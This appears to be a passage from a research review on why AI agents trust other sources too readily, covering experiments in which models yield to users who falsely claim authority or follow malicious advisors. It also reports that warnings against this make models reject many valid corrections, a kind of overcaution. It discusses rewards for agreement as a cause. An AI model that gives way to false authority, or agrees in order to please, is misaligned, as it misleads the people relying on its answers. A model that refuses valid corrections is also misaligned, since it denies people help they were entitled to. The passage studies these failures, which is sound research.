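Instructions are less precise than training. When Basta and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to change an answer only for reasons that held up on review, it gave way to users who wrongly claimed authority in 11 percent of conversations, down from 97 percent. But it also accepted only 38 percent of valid corrections from users who claimed authority, down from 99 percent.

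### Which causes the results favour

The experiments with prompts and harnesses suggest that agents can judge sources better than they usually do. Of the four accounts, Anthropic's fits this best, because it is the only one that starts from the idea that agents have knowledge they don't use. But agents that had learned trust from human text or from rewards for agreement could also respond to a warning, so these experiments cannot show where the habit of trust came from.

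Rewards for agreement have the strongest independent support, from the mathematics and from training experiments that raised or lowered acceptance. They also help explain why groups side with a mistaken majority. Early guesses probably contribute, but the evidence varies by task. Inherited trust is still a guess, and on its own it does not explain why agents neglect an honest colleague's decisive fact.

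Researchers could separate these causes by giving the scripted-scout test to one model at several stages of its training. Trust learned from text should be present from the start. Trust from cooperative training should appear as the model learns to follow instructions, and trust from rewards for agreement should grow with preference training. If an early guess is the cause, agents should miss broken cameras as well as lies at every stage. The researchers would have to record the agents' explanations as well as their routes.

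### The price of general suspicion

A warning that makes agents doubt everyone helps on average only if dishonest partners are common. In *Under the Influence*, the warning raised success by 18.1 points when the advisor was malicious and lowered it by 15.6 when the advisor was helpful. If these gains and losses matter equally, the warning improves average success only when more than 46 percent of advisors are malicious. If 5 percent are malicious, it lowers average success by about 14 points.

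Ignoring the advisor altogether would have broken even at 33 percent, and the harness broke even at 32 percent. These thresholds would be lower if following bad advice did much more harm than missing good advice, as it may when the bad advice leads to a virus.

Suspicion of a particular pattern can backfire too. In Anthropic's test with scouts, one liar contradicts several honest sources, whereas in the hidden-profile test, one informed member may have to contradict everyone else. An agent that always discounted the lone dissenter would do better on the first test and worse on the second, and one that always deferred to the dissenter would do the reverse. Anthropic therefore warns that making an agent more trusting or more suspicious across the board would fix one failure and worsen the other. However, Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so improving on one need not mean getting worse on the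 other.

Anthropic argues that people manage this balance partly through institutions. Courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and concern for reputation discourages repeated lying. Agents mostly lack such supports, and may have no record to consult when they meet a new partner. If the convoy's agent could see how often each scout had been wrong, and in which direction, it could doubt one scout without doubting them all.
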